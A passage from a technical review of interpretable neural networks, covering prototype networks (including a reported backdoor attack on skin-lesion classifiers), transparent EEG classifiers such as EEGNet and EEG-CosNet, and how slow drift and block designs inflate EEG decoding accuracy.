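Baniecki and Biecek showed that a prototype network can classify well with prototypes that make no sense. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer as its encoder, to recognise birds. They then replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars and trained it a little further. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with one encoder, from 86.1% to 83.6% with another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one explanation, the main evidence that a bird was a least auklet, a small seabird, was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

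An honest developer would not choose such prototypes, and a user who saw whole cars would notice. The experiment still matters because the class score remains an exact sum of similarities, yet neither that sum nor high accuracy shows that the network matches patches for the reasons a person would assume. A match between two black wings looks convincing, but the network may be matching only the colour, as it seems to do with blue birds and blue cars.

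The team also attacked versions of PIP-Net that use CNN encoders, using photographs of skin lesions. They trained the networks to change their diagnosis whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the prototypes' activity close to the original. The pattern changed the diagnosis in 82–91% of cases, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.1–4.8 points. The attacker must control the training, so the main risk is in networks from untrusted sources. Baniecki and Biecek expect such attacks to be easier to spot in concept bottleneck models with human-labelled concepts, but those models need every concept labelled in every training image.

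### Replacing the encoder

The most direct fix is an encoder in which each output cell depends only on a small patch of the image. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) built Proto-BagNet by putting a BagNet with 33-pixel patches before the prototypes. They trained it to detect drusen in OCT scans of the retina, with five prototypes for diseased eyes and five for healthy ones. Each prototype's score is the average of its five best matches, so the network can use several lesions.

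An ophthalmologist recognised drusen in all five disease prototypes, even without seeing the rest of the scans. On 40 annotated test images, 84% of the patches that best matched these prototypes contained drusen. When the team masked everything except the best matches for all ten prototypes, the AUC hardly changed (0.9918 against 0.9916), as expected of a network that computes its scores from those patches alone. An ordinary ProtoPNet is not guaranteed to compute its scores this way.

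The accuracy cost was larger than the team's description of the networks as comparable suggests.

| Network | Accuracy | Share of diseased eyes detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 94.0% |

Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 diseased eyes, compared with two for ResNet-50 and one for ProtoPNet. The small patches explain only part of this gap, since the BagNet without prototypes missed about six. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some features that make the explanations clearer, such as penalties for scattered and duplicate prototypes, trade off against accuracy.

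*COMIX* (2025) combines prototypes with a B-cos encoder, whose features can be traced to single pixels despite their large receptive fields. The encoder computes a cell's features as z = W(x)x, so the product p·z with a prototype p is an exact sum of pixel contributions. ProtoPNet's similarity is the logarithm of a ratio of distances, which can't be split this way, so an exact trace requires a different similarity measure. Using a B-cos encoder also lowers the network's accuracy. *FaCT* too criticizes prototype networks for their opaque encoders, but it replaces the prototypes with a sparse autoencoder.

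Another option is to change only the explanation. *Keep the Faith* (2023) calls ProtoPNet's boxes misleading and computes finer maps of how the input produced each similarity score. But with these maps, one can no longer show a prototype as a patch cut from a photograph, which was much of ProtoPNet's appeal.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents the newest fix, which is for vision transformers. It compares the parts of an object, and pairs of parts, with prototypes for each class. Each part or pair contributes one term to the logit, computed only from the patches in it. A perfect match contributes zero, and a worse match lowers the logit. The pairs let the network use combinations of two parts, which a sum over separate patches cannot express. However, the output can still be traced only to a whole part or pair, not to the pixels within it.

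## Small networks for brain signals with every weight on view

Most prototype networks do much of their calculation in an opaque encoder. If the task allows it, a designer can instead build a network small enough for a person to inspect every weight. EEG suits this approach because researchers know roughly how its signals arise and can choose layers to match.

### Temporal and spatial filters

Two seconds of EEG from 21 electrodes, at 64 samples per second, form a grid of 21 rows and 128 columns. The grid resembles a small image but has a different structure. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a CNN can combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. In EEG, each source of electrical current in the brain changes the voltage over much of the scalp, so every electrode records approximately the sum of the voltages from many sources.

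A spatial filter undoes some of this mixing by computing a weighted sum of all electrode signals at each moment, with one weight per electrode. Suppose one source reaches electrodes A and B with strengths 1 and 0.5, and another reaches them with strengths 0.5 and 1. A filter with the weights (1, −0.5) passes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 of the first source and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 of the second.

A temporal filter slides along the recording and picks out a rhythm. Neuroscientists divide brain rhythms into frequency bands, such as delta (below 4 Hz, or cycles per second), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–12 Hz) and beta (roughly 12–30 Hz). A filter whose weights rise and fall ten times per second responds to alpha waves and largely ignores much slower or faster ones. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* uses filters that cover all electrodes at once but only a short stretch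 of time, on the grounds that EEG has no obvious hierarchy of small and large patterns across the scalp but does have one in time, where slow rhythms can contain faster ones.

### ShallowConvNet and EEGNet

The same study introduced ShallowConvNet, which imitates an older method called filter bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP). The network has four steps:

1. Temporal filters, each 25 samples long, produce filtered copies of the recording.
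2. Spatial filters combine the electrodes.
3. The network squares the results, averages them over short stretches of time and takes the logarithm.
4. A linear layer turns these values into class scores.

The third step measures the strength, or power, of a rhythm by averaging its squared values. The wave (3, −3, 3, −3) has an average of 0, so averaging alone would erase it, but the average of its squares is 9.

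The study tested its networks on recordings of people who moved or imagined moving. With frequencies below 4 Hz removed to reduce the influence of eye movements, ShallowConvNet reached about 85% accuracy, compared with 82% for FBCSP, 83% for a five-layer network called DeepConvNet, and 78% for a 31-layer residual network. With those frequencies included, DeepConvNet was slightly ahead of ShallowConvNet (84.0% against 83.2%). Greater depth therefore helped little or not at all, unlike in image recognition.

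ShallowConvNet is still hard to interpret, because each spatial filter has a separate weight for every electrode in every filtered copy of the signal. With 40 temporal filters, 40 spatial filters and 19 electrodes, that makes 30,400 weights. Each spatial filter combines all 40 copies, so a reader cannot tell which rhythm it detects.

Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2016) removed this mixing in *EEGNet*. Each of its spatial filters works on the output of only one temporal filter, so a reader can match a scalp map to a frequency range. This also reduces the number of weights. EEGNet has 796 to 2,322, depending on the task and version, compared with 40,644 to 175,727 for ShallowConvNet and DeepConvNet.

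The team compared the networks on four tasks, including recognising imagined movements and the brain's response to an error. When each network was trained and tested on the same person's data, the larger version of EEGNet matched or beat both bigger networks on every task. The bigger networks also had no clear advantage in classifying recordings from new people. A traditional method without a neural network beat all the networks at recognising the error response.

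Lawhern and colleagues also removed filters to see which ones the network needed. Their test network had four spatial filters and detected whether a person had just seen a target image. With all four filters, the AUC was 0.905. Without the second filter, it was 0.908, although that filter had shown a relationship between theta and beta activity that earlier studies of this brain response had not noted. With only the second filter, the AUC was 0.711, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The filter carried information, but the other three made it redundant. They tested only one split of the data, so small differences mean little.

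A reader can interpret the first two layers of EEGNet but not the whole path to the output, because later layers apply non-linear functions, filter the signals again over time and mix them. The team therefore used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method, to explain single predictions.

### Sinc filters

An ordinary temporal filter can take any shape, so someone has to work out which frequencies it passes. A sinc filter is a band-pass filter by construction. It has only two trainable numbers, the lowest and highest frequencies that it lets through. With these cut-offs written as f₁ and f₂, in cycles per sample, the weight n samples from the centre is

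g(n) = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n),

where sinc(z) = sin(z)/z and sinc(0) = 1. At 125 samples per second, the cut-offs 8 and 12 Hz correspond to f₁ = 0.064 and f₂ = 0.096. The weight is then 0.064 at the centre, −0.060 six samples away and 0.048 twelve samples away, which traces a fading wave of about 10 Hz. An ideal band-pass filter would be infinitely long, so a real one has to cut the wave off and its frequency limits are less sharp.

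In *EEG Motor Execution Decoding via Interpretable Sinc-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Borra, Fantozzi and Magosso added a sinc-convolutional layer to a CNN for recognising movements, and accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.4%. The same researchers built Sinc-ShallowNet, which links spatial filters to individual sinc filters, and report in *Interpretable and Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network for EEG Decoding* that it outperformed a traditional algorithm and other CNNs. *Sinc-based convolutional neural networks for motor imagery classification* (2021) makes the same change to EEGNet's first layer.

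A sinc filter is easier to interpret but less flexible, because it cannot learn an irregular waveform or pass two separate bands. Knowing a filter's band also does not reveal how much that band matters for a prediction, so Borra and colleagues used a gradient-based method to find out.

### EEG-CosNet

Schirrmeister and Ball (2025) wanted a network that a reader can follow from the electrodes to the prediction. In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, they present EEG-CosNet, which classifies recordings as healthy or pathological. It has 64 spatial filters, and each is paired with one waveform that lasts a second (64 samples). The network computes a prediction from two seconds of EEG as follows:

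1. Each spatial filter reduces the 21 electrodes to a single signal.
2. The filter's waveform slides along that signal. At each position t, the network computes the absolute cosine similarity c_k(t) between waveform k and the second of signal under it.
3. The network averages c_k(t) over all positions, which gives one number m_k per filter.
4. A linear classifier computes the logit for "pathological" as Σ_k v_k m_k, where v_k is the weight of filter k. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−logit)), turns it into a probability.

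The spatial filters have 64 × 21 = 1,344 weights, the waveforms 64 × 64 = 4,096 and the classifier 64, which makes 5,504 in total. EEGNet has fewer weights, but EEG-CosNet is easier to follow because its filters stay separate until the final sum.

A smaller example, with two electrodes, three samples per electrode and waveforms two samples long, shows the whole calculation. Electrode A records (2, 8, 6) and electrode B records (1, 1, 7).

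The first spatial filter has the weights (1, −1), so its signal is A − B = (1, 7, −1). Its waveform is (1, −1), a fast change. At the first position, the signal under the waveform is (1, 7), and the similarity is |1 − 7| / (√2 × √50) = 6/10 = 0.6. At the second position, the similarity is |7 + 1| / 10 = 0.8. The average similarity is 0.7.

The second spatial filter has the weights (0, 1), so it passes B = (1, 1, 7) unchanged. The filter's waveform is (1, 1), a slow wave. The similarities are 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9.

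If the classifier weights are −2 for the fast waveform and 3 for the slow one, the logit is

−2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.9 = −1.4 + 2.7 = 1.3,

which corresponds to a 79% probability that the recording is pathological. The fast waveform contributes −1.4 and the slow one 2.7. Each contribution also divides exactly over time. The slow waveform's 2.7, for example, consists of 1.5 from the first position and 1.2 from the second.

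One can continue the trace to the electrodes by treating the signal's norm as a constant, as a B-cos trace does with its scaling factors. At the first position of the fast waveform, electrode A then accounts for the whole similarity of 0.6, because B does not change there. But the trace leaves out B's effect on the norm. If B had recorded zeros, the norm would have been larger and the similarity only 0.51.

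EEG-CosNet cannot use the overall strength of a recording, because cosine similarity stays the same when every voltage is multiplied by ten. It measures how closely the signal follows a waveform, and the squared cosine is the waveform's share of the signal's energy at that position. Taking the absolute value makes a wave and its upside-down copy count equally. Even a perfectly steady rhythm averages less than 1, because the waveform moves in and out of step with it as it slides along the signal. The average for a pure sine wave is about 0.64.

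The final sum, like the sum over patches in a BagNet, cannot represent interactions between features. For example, a slow wave at the temples adds the same amount to the logit whether or not there is a normal alpha rhythm at the back of the head.

### Learning from an invertible network

Schirrmeister and Ball distilled EEG-CosNet from a larger network, EEG-InvNet, using that network's probabilities as training targets instead of the doctors' labels. Probabilities contain more information than the labels, which are only "pathological" or "healthy". A probability of 0.55, for instance, marks a recording as a borderline case.

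EEG-InvNet is invertible, which means that one can recover the input exactly from the output. Its main building block, the coupling layer, divides its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂) and y₂ = x₂.

Here f is a small convolutional network, which does not have to be invertible. Since y₂ still contains x₂, we can recompute f(x₂) and subtract it from y₁ to recover x₁. For example, if x₁ = 3 and f(x₂) = 5, then y₁ = 8, and 8 − 5 = 3.

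The layers turn each two-second recording into a point in a space with 21 × 128 = 2,688 dimensions, where each class has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The network predicts the class whose distribution makes the point more probable. Running the network backwards from the centre of a distribution produces an artificial EEG signal typical of that class.

These signals suggested an unexpected difference below 0.5 Hz between healthy and pathological recordings. But they are hard to interpret because they show many features at once. The researchers note that an alpha wave in the healthy signal may not indicate health by itself. They also looked for signals at single electrodes that would indicate a class regardless of what the other electrodes recorded, and for several electrodes they found none. EEG-CosNet was meant to show more fully what the larger network had learned.

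Schirrmeister and Ball used the Temple University Hospital Abnormal Corpus for both networks. It contains 2,993 clinical recordings from patients with and without conditions such as epilepsy, stroke and Alzheimer's disease, with labels taken from medical reports. They used two minutes of each recording and tested the networks on the standard set of 276 recordings.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
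| EEG-CosNet | 82.6% |
| EEGNet | 83.4% |
| ShallowConvNet | 84.1% |
| DeepConvNet | 84.6% |
| EEG-InvNet | 85.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 86.2% |

EEG-CosNet was 2.9 points less accurate than its teacher, a difference of about eight of the 276 recordings, so chance may explain part of the gap. It was 0.8 to 3.6 points less accurate than the four ordinary networks. The results for those four networks come from a 2020 study, and Schirrmeister and Ball did not tune their own training extensively, so differences in data preparation or training may also have affected the comparison. They give no accuracy for an EEG-CosNet trained on the labels alone, so it is unclear whether distillation made the small network more accurate.

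EEG-CosNet made the same prediction as EEG-InvNet for 88.8% of the test data. Two networks with these accuracies would agree about 73% of the time if their errors were unrelated, so the student clearly learned much of what its teacher does. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of the networks must be right on the other 11.2%. Their accuracies imply that the teacher was right on about 7% of the test data and the student on about 4%.

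The student's weights fully explain its own predictions, but only approximately explain its teacher's. They cannot explain the teacher's prediction where the two networks disagree, and even where the predictions match, the networks may have used different features. Schirrmeister and Ball suggest that EEG-InvNet relies on additional features or interactions that EEG-CosNet cannot represent.

### Weights and patterns

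Even a correct account of a network can mislead someone who wants to learn about the brain. An electrode with a large weight does not necessarily record the activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

In their simplest example, channel 1 records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only d. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, with weights (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, although the signal appears only in channel 1. If s = 2 and d = 10, the channels record 12 and 10, and their contributions to the output are 12 and −10. This trace is complete and faithful, but anyone who reads it as a map of the signal will wrongly conclude that channel 2 contains a lot of it.

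An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, two classes differed only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels was correlated. The best classifier gave channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlated with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong part of the brain.

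The weights of a spatial filter have to pass the signal and also cancel the noise, and a reader cannot separate the two purposes by looking at them. Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the filter from the pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a single linear output, the pattern a is proportional to

Σw,

where w contains the filter's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, which describes how they vary together. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one channel and the filter's output.

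In the first example, suppose that s and d are uncorrelated and have variances S and D. Channel 1 has variance S + D, channel 2 has variance D, and their covariance is D. The pattern is then

(S + D − D, D − D) = (S, 0),

which correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. Weights and patterns have the same shape only in special cases, such as uncorrelated channels with equal variances. EEG channels are almost always correlated because each source reaches many electrodes.

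The correction is still in use. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. The paper interprets only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

EEG-CosNet's published scalp maps also show patterns. Schirrmeister and Ball multiplied the spatial filters by the covariance of the electrodes, and the classifier weights by the covariance of the averaged similarities. The maps therefore differ from the weights the network uses to compute a prediction. A reader needs the weights to trace a prediction and the patterns to see where on the scalp the filtered signal appears. Patterns also depend on the quality of the filter, so if a filter's output mixes two brain sources, its map will mix them too.

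### xEEGNet and InterpretableCNN

Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of weights much further. They built *xEEGNet* by simplifying ShallowConvNet step by step. ShallowConvNet's temporal filters had barely changed from their random starting values during training, so plotting them would have shown almost nothing the network had learned. This may be partly because training used a low learning rate and often stopped after very few epochs. The team replaced these filters with seven fixed ones, each for one frequency band.

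The finished network, xEEGNet, has one spatial filter per band. It measures the power of each filtered signal over the whole four-second window, converts it to decibels, and multiplies it by one weight per class. The last layer has no bias, so the contributions of the seven bands add up exactly to each logit. With 19 electrodes and three classes, the network has 133 spatial weights, 21 class weights and 14 normalisation weights, for a total of 168, compared with 34,803 in the ShallowConvNet that the team started from.

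The task was to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people. The team split them into training, validation and test groups in 50 different ways, with each person in only one group per split. The table also includes logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which used only the average power in the seven bands as input.

| Model | Median accuracy | Mean accuracy |
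|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| xEEGNet | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Logistic regression | 52.4% | 52.0% |

Removing more than 99% of the weights therefore lowered the median accuracy by 1.5 points and did not lower the mean. But none of these models is accurate enough for diagnosis, and the small differences between them suggest that the larger network extracted little information beyond the power in each band. Accuracy also depended heavily on which people were in the test group. For xEEGNet, it ranged from 34.4%, about the same as guessing, to 74.5%.

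The readable weights were only partly stable across the 50 versions. The theta band always counted most towards Alzheimer's disease, but the alpha band counted most towards the healthy class in 40 versions and towards frontotemporal dementia in the other ten. A reader who saw only one version could not tell which of its weights would change with a different training group. The scalp maps also need caution, because Zanola and colleagues plot the weights of the spatial filters rather than the patterns. According to Haufe and colleagues' argument, such maps show how the network combines the electrodes, but not where the relevant activity appears on the scalp.

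InterpretableCNN first unmixes the electrode signals and then filters each resulting signal over time, in the same order as EEG-CosNet. It ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so each logit can also be split into contributions from different times. Cui, Lan and colleagues (2021) developed it to detect drowsy drivers and described it in *EEG-based Cross-Subject Driver Drowsiness Recognition with an Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network*. Tested on each of 11 people after training on the others, it averaged 78.35% accuracy, compared with 71.75–75.19% for other deep networks and 53.40–72.68% for conventional methods.

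The same design performed much worse on a harder problem. In *Task-Related EEG as a Biomarker for Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, Li, Wang and Li (2025) used it to identify healthy people who carry a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, with an average AUC of only 0.61. The maps often highlighted theta and alpha activity in plausible places, but they did not explain every error. In two examples, the displayed rhythms resembled those of one group, but the network predicted the other.

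## What traces of brain-signal classifiers have shown about the brain

When a network's weights link theta activity to Alzheimer's disease, drawing conclusions about both the network and the disease involves three separate claims: that the network uses theta activity, that theta activity differs between patients and healthy people, and that it reflects the brain process the researcher wants to study.

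Claims about the network, the recordings and the brain each need their own evidence. Researchers can show that a network uses a feature by tracing the network's output or removing the feature from its input. They can show that the feature differs between groups by measuring it in the recordings without any network. They have to rule out other sources, such as eye movements, muscle activity or slow changes at the electrodes, to tie the feature to a brain process.

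A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the classifier relies on a channel to cancel noise, even though that channel is the same in both classes. A real difference between groups can also come from the eyes rather than the brain.

### Slow activity in clinical recordings

Schirrmeister and Ball used EEG-InvNet to generate a prototype, or typical signal, for each class. The healthy prototype had stronger alpha waves at the back of the head, which fits earlier findings. The two prototypes also had clearly different average voltages at the forehead electrodes. Schirrmeister and Ball had not expected this difference, which lies below 0.5 Hz, and traced it from their visualisations back to the recordings.

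The pair also optimised signals for single electrodes, filling the other electrodes with thousands of signals from the training data. Large slow waves at the temples, a well-known sign of disease, indicated pathology. The difference at the forehead also appeared again. This method cannot find features that involve several electrodes, such as two regions oscillating in step.

Schirrmeister and Ball then removed all frequencies above 0.5 Hz, which left only the average voltage and a wave that completes one cycle in each two-second window, and trained new networks on this signal. EEG-InvNet still reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 85.5% on the full signal. EEG-CosNet, with waveforms as long as the window, reached 75.0%. A simple Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data with eight bell-shaped distributions, also reached 75.4%, using only three numbers per electrode. About half of the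 recordings in the corpus are pathological, so all three models did much better than guessing.

These results show that very slow activity contains information about the diagnosis. They are weaker evidence that the original network relies on it, because a network trained only on slow activity has nothing else to use. A more direct test would be to remove the slow activity from the original network's input and count how many predictions change.

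Schirrmeister and Ball also checked the recordings themselves. Below 0.5 Hz, healthy recordings had larger average amplitudes than pathological recordings at the front of the head and smaller amplitudes at the temples. They know of no earlier description of the frontal difference and doubt that anyone would have looked for it without the visualisations.

The feature's origin is uncertain. One suggestion is that some patients move their eyes less because disease has impaired their control of the eye muscles. Each eye has a steady voltage between its front and back, so eye movements strongly affect the signals at the forehead electrodes. If this explanation is right, the feature could still help to recognise patients, but it would not show that their frontal cortex works differently.

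### Maps that resemble the EEG

EEG researchers more often apply post-hoc methods to ordinary networks, and then even the features the network uses are uncertain. In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) compared two such methods on EEGNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network designed for images.

In one task, 26 people looked at pictures of wood, a flower and an apple, and the networks had to identify the picture from 0.75 seconds of EEG. In the other, the networks had to use recordings from 20 people to distinguish the half-second before a tone from the half-second after it. The team tested the networks only on people whose data was not in the training set. It also trained logistic regression on single moments of the recordings and reported the accuracy at the best moment.

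| Task | Guessing | Logistic regression | EEGNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pictures | 33% | 44% | 52% | 53% |
| Before or after a tone | 50% | 59% | 69% | 63% |

EEGNet and ResNet18 were about equally accurate on the pictures. Both networks' maps highlighted roughly the first 0.3 seconds, when the brain's response is strongest, but they highlighted different parts of the head. EEGNet's maps centred on the back of the head, where responses to images are usually strong. ResNet18's highlighted the back and front with Grad-CAM and the centre with a gradient map. EEGNet's maps also differed by method after a tone, with the gradient map highlighting the temples and the Grad-CAM map the front of the head.

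The gradient maps for the half-second before the tone resembled those for the half-second after it. This makes sense if the network identifies silence by the absence of a response, since its output then depends on the same electrodes and times. Grad-CAM, which keeps only positive evidence, produced faint, diffuse maps for the silent period. Someone who reads the gradient map as a picture of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the brain responded to the tone before it played.

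Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues measured interpretability by how closely a map resembled the EEG. They correlated the map with the absolute size of the person's EEG responses at each moment and took the highest correlation. The table shows the averages over participants.

| Map | EEGNet, pictures | ResNet18, pictures | EEGNet, tones | ResNet18, tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
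| Grad-CAM, early layer | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The team concludes that EEGNet's features are more similar to the EEG, but this is true only for Grad-CAM at the early layer. With gradient maps, ResNet18 scored slightly higher on both tasks. EEGNet merges all electrodes in its second layer, so its later maps cannot differ between electrodes, which probably explains the zeros.

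The high scores at the early layer may also be weak evidence of what EEGNet learned. At that layer, Grad-CAM only adds up filtered copies of the recording, so the map tends to resemble the recording whatever the later layers do. An electrode with a strong signal appears in the map even if the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues acknowledge that some resemblance is expected in the layer closest to the input.

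Resemblance to the data is a poor measure of interpretability. A plot of the absolute EEG would get a perfect score but contain no information about the network. A faithful map would score badly if the network relied on electrodes with weak signals or used some electrodes to cancel noise. The team cautions that a low score doesn't mean the network learned something irrelevant, because it may have found patterns that disappear when researchers average many trials.

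### Recognising the image or the recording time

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could use half a second of EEG to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people had each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind. All 50 photographs of a kind appeared in one 25-second block, followed by a 10-second blank screen. The team used most of the recordings from each block for training and the rest for testing.

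This design has a serious flaw: a network could classify test trials correctly by detecting which block they came from, without any information about the image. EEG drifts over time, so recordings made seconds apart resemble each other more than recordings made minutes apart, and every test trial came from the same block as many training trials with the same label.

In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues repeated the experiment with six new people, once with the images in blocks and once in random order. They also relabelled each random-order trial with its block number, although each block now contained many kinds of object. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2022) added tests of EEGNet and other networks in *Confounds in the Data*. The table shows results for EEGNet and for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard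 method that scores classes with weighted sums of the voltages. The ranges cover different people or runs, and the data still contained the slow drift.

| Design | EEGNet | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, training and test trials from the same blocks | 79.2% | 94.4% |
| Original data, tested on a new person | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| New data in blocks, training and test trials from the same blocks | 56.8–96.8% | 99.9–100% |
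| Random order, labelled by object | 1.2–4.6% | 2.5–3.6% |
| Random order, labelled by block number | 90.0–99.7% | 99.8–100% |
| Blocks, tested on a second run in the same order | 1.4–5.0% | 2.2–40.5% |
| Blocks, tested on a run in a different order | 0.9–1.0% | 2.7–3.3% |

Brain responses differ between people, so the failure on new people is not conclusive by itself. But the classifiers also failed on the same person when the images came in random order, and they easily learned block numbers that had nothing to do with the images. Even a separate test run is unreliable if it uses the same order, because the time since the start of the run still predicts the class.

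Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that slow drift had inflated the original accuracy but argued that proper filtering removes most of it. Their best network still reached 48.8% accuracy using only frequencies of 55–95 Hz. They also tested their networks on the blank periods between blocks, which should resemble the neighbouring blocks if drift matters. The networks assigned the blank periods to one of the two neighbouring classes in 4–9% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. This is weaker evidence against drift than it looks, because a network trained on people viewing images may not transfer to people viewing a blank screen.

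Palazzo and colleagues blamed the strong drift in Li and colleagues' data on sessions of more than 23 minutes without breaks, whereas their own sessions had lasted about four minutes. When they recorded brain signals with the images in random order and labelled them by block number, accuracy was only 5–11%, so their data may contain less drift. But when they labelled the same signals by object, accuracy was 2–3%, no better than guessing. They attributed this low accuracy to the random order, which they believe weakens the brain's response to each image.

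Using only high frequencies does not remove the problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, put EEG caps on ten watermelons and labelled the recordings as if the melons had viewed the 40 blocks of images. A simple CNN predicted the image labels with 88.8% accuracy, and with 42.2% when it had only the 55–95 Hz band. With recordings of people who had been listening to speech, it reached 61.6% in that band. The strength of people's fast rhythms also drifts over minutes, so no filter can separate this drift from responses to images. The watermelon results show that accuracy close to Palazzo and colleagues' 48.8% is possible without a brain, but the recordings lasted more than an hour, so we cannot use them to estimate how much of that 48.8% came from the same effect.

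A much larger experiment suggests that EEG contains a little information about the object a person is viewing. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, one person viewed 40,000 images in random order over ten sessions, with a pause after every image. EEGNet reached 7.0% accuracy and the SVM 5.0%, both significantly above the 2.5% expected from guessing. The person's average EEG showed a clear response to the images in all 100 runs, so inattention probably does not explain the low accuracy.

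The problem extends beyond images. Xu and colleagues labelled recordings from a watermelon using the labelling scheme of a standard emotion dataset. Accuracy was 88.7% when training and test samples came from the same one-minute segments, but fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing, when each segment was used only for training or only for testing. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) also uses a watermelon with random labels as a control for the emotion dataset.

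### Where a trace helps and where only an experiment does

A trace could have exposed the original study's reliance on slow drift. Li and colleagues found that classifiers did well on that data even with a single millisecond of EEG, taken from a random point in the trial. The brain's response to an image changes within a fraction of a second, so a classifier that works equally well at any moment is probably using something else. If an electrode's voltage stayed 20 microvolts above its average throughout one block, a trace of a network that used this would show a constant contribution from that electrode, which would give a neuroscientist good reason to be suspicious. Filtering out the drift would then test whether the network depends on it. When Li and colleagues did this, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32%.

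Tracing could not have shown what the remaining 32% meant. In the original design, all pandas appear in one block, and that block contains only pandas. Training a network to recognise "panda" therefore uses the same recordings and labels as training it to recognise "block 7", and produces the same weights and the same traces. Even with the SVM, whose scores can be traced exactly to single voltages, no one could tell from the contributions whether they come from seeing a panda or from the time of the recording.

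A plausible map does not prove that a network has learned how the brain responds to objects. *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features* (2018) used the block-design recordings to map which electrodes mattered for each kind of object. The researchers suppressed one electrode at a time and measured how much worse the network matched the EEG to the image. The maps first highlighted the back of the head, over the visual cortex, and later the front and sides. For pianos and electric guitars, they highlighted areas near the auditory cortex. The researchers took this agreement with neuroscience as a sign that the maps were reliable. But the network may have been recognising blocks rather than objects, and signals near the auditory cortex can differ between a piano block and other blocks for reasons unrelated to pianos.

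A classifier's errors sometimes give a better warning than traces that it has learned the time of recording. When Xu and colleagues tested networks on blocks of watermelon trials whose classes they had left out of training, the networks assigned 79% of the trials to the classes recorded just before or after. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a block-design dataset of people imagining writing letters. The classifier mostly confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters written with similar movements. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, the classifier may have learned the time of recording.

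Researchers have to change the experiment to separate the effect of the image from the effect of when it was shown. They can randomise the order of the images or test on a new run with a different order. Xu and colleagues recommend never splitting a continuous recording that has a single label between training and test data.

Schirrmeister and Ball's clinical study met this condition, because each recording was entirely in either the training set or the test set. Their networks could not have succeeded by recognising parts of recordings used in training. But patients and healthy people may differ in age, alertness or medication, any of which could affect slow activity at the forehead. To test the eye-movement explanation, researchers could record new patients with an eye tracker and check whether the frontal difference remains among people who move their eyes equally often.

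## Testing whether a built-in trace can be believed

The block-design experiments showed that even a correct trace cannot reveal whether a network has learned about pandas or about the time of recording. Built-in traces may also be incorrect, even when they are complete. The bird classifier of Baniecki and Biecek had a complete trace, but it matched a bird's eye to a headlight.

### One output, many exact traces

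Take a network that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁x₂. At (2, 3) the output is 6. There are several ways to write this as W(x)x:

- W(x) = (x₂, 0) gives contributions of 6 and 0.
- W(x) = (0, x₁) gives 0 and 6.
- W(x) = (x₂/2, x₁/2) gives 3 and 3.

Each formula is exact for every input. Adding any vector at right angles to x gives another exact trace. For example, adding (30, −20) to (3, 0) changes the contributions to 66 and −60, which still sum to 6.

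Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, so the two separate effects add up to 12. No division of 6 between the two inputs can match both effects, so a reader cannot tell from completeness what would happen if an input changed.

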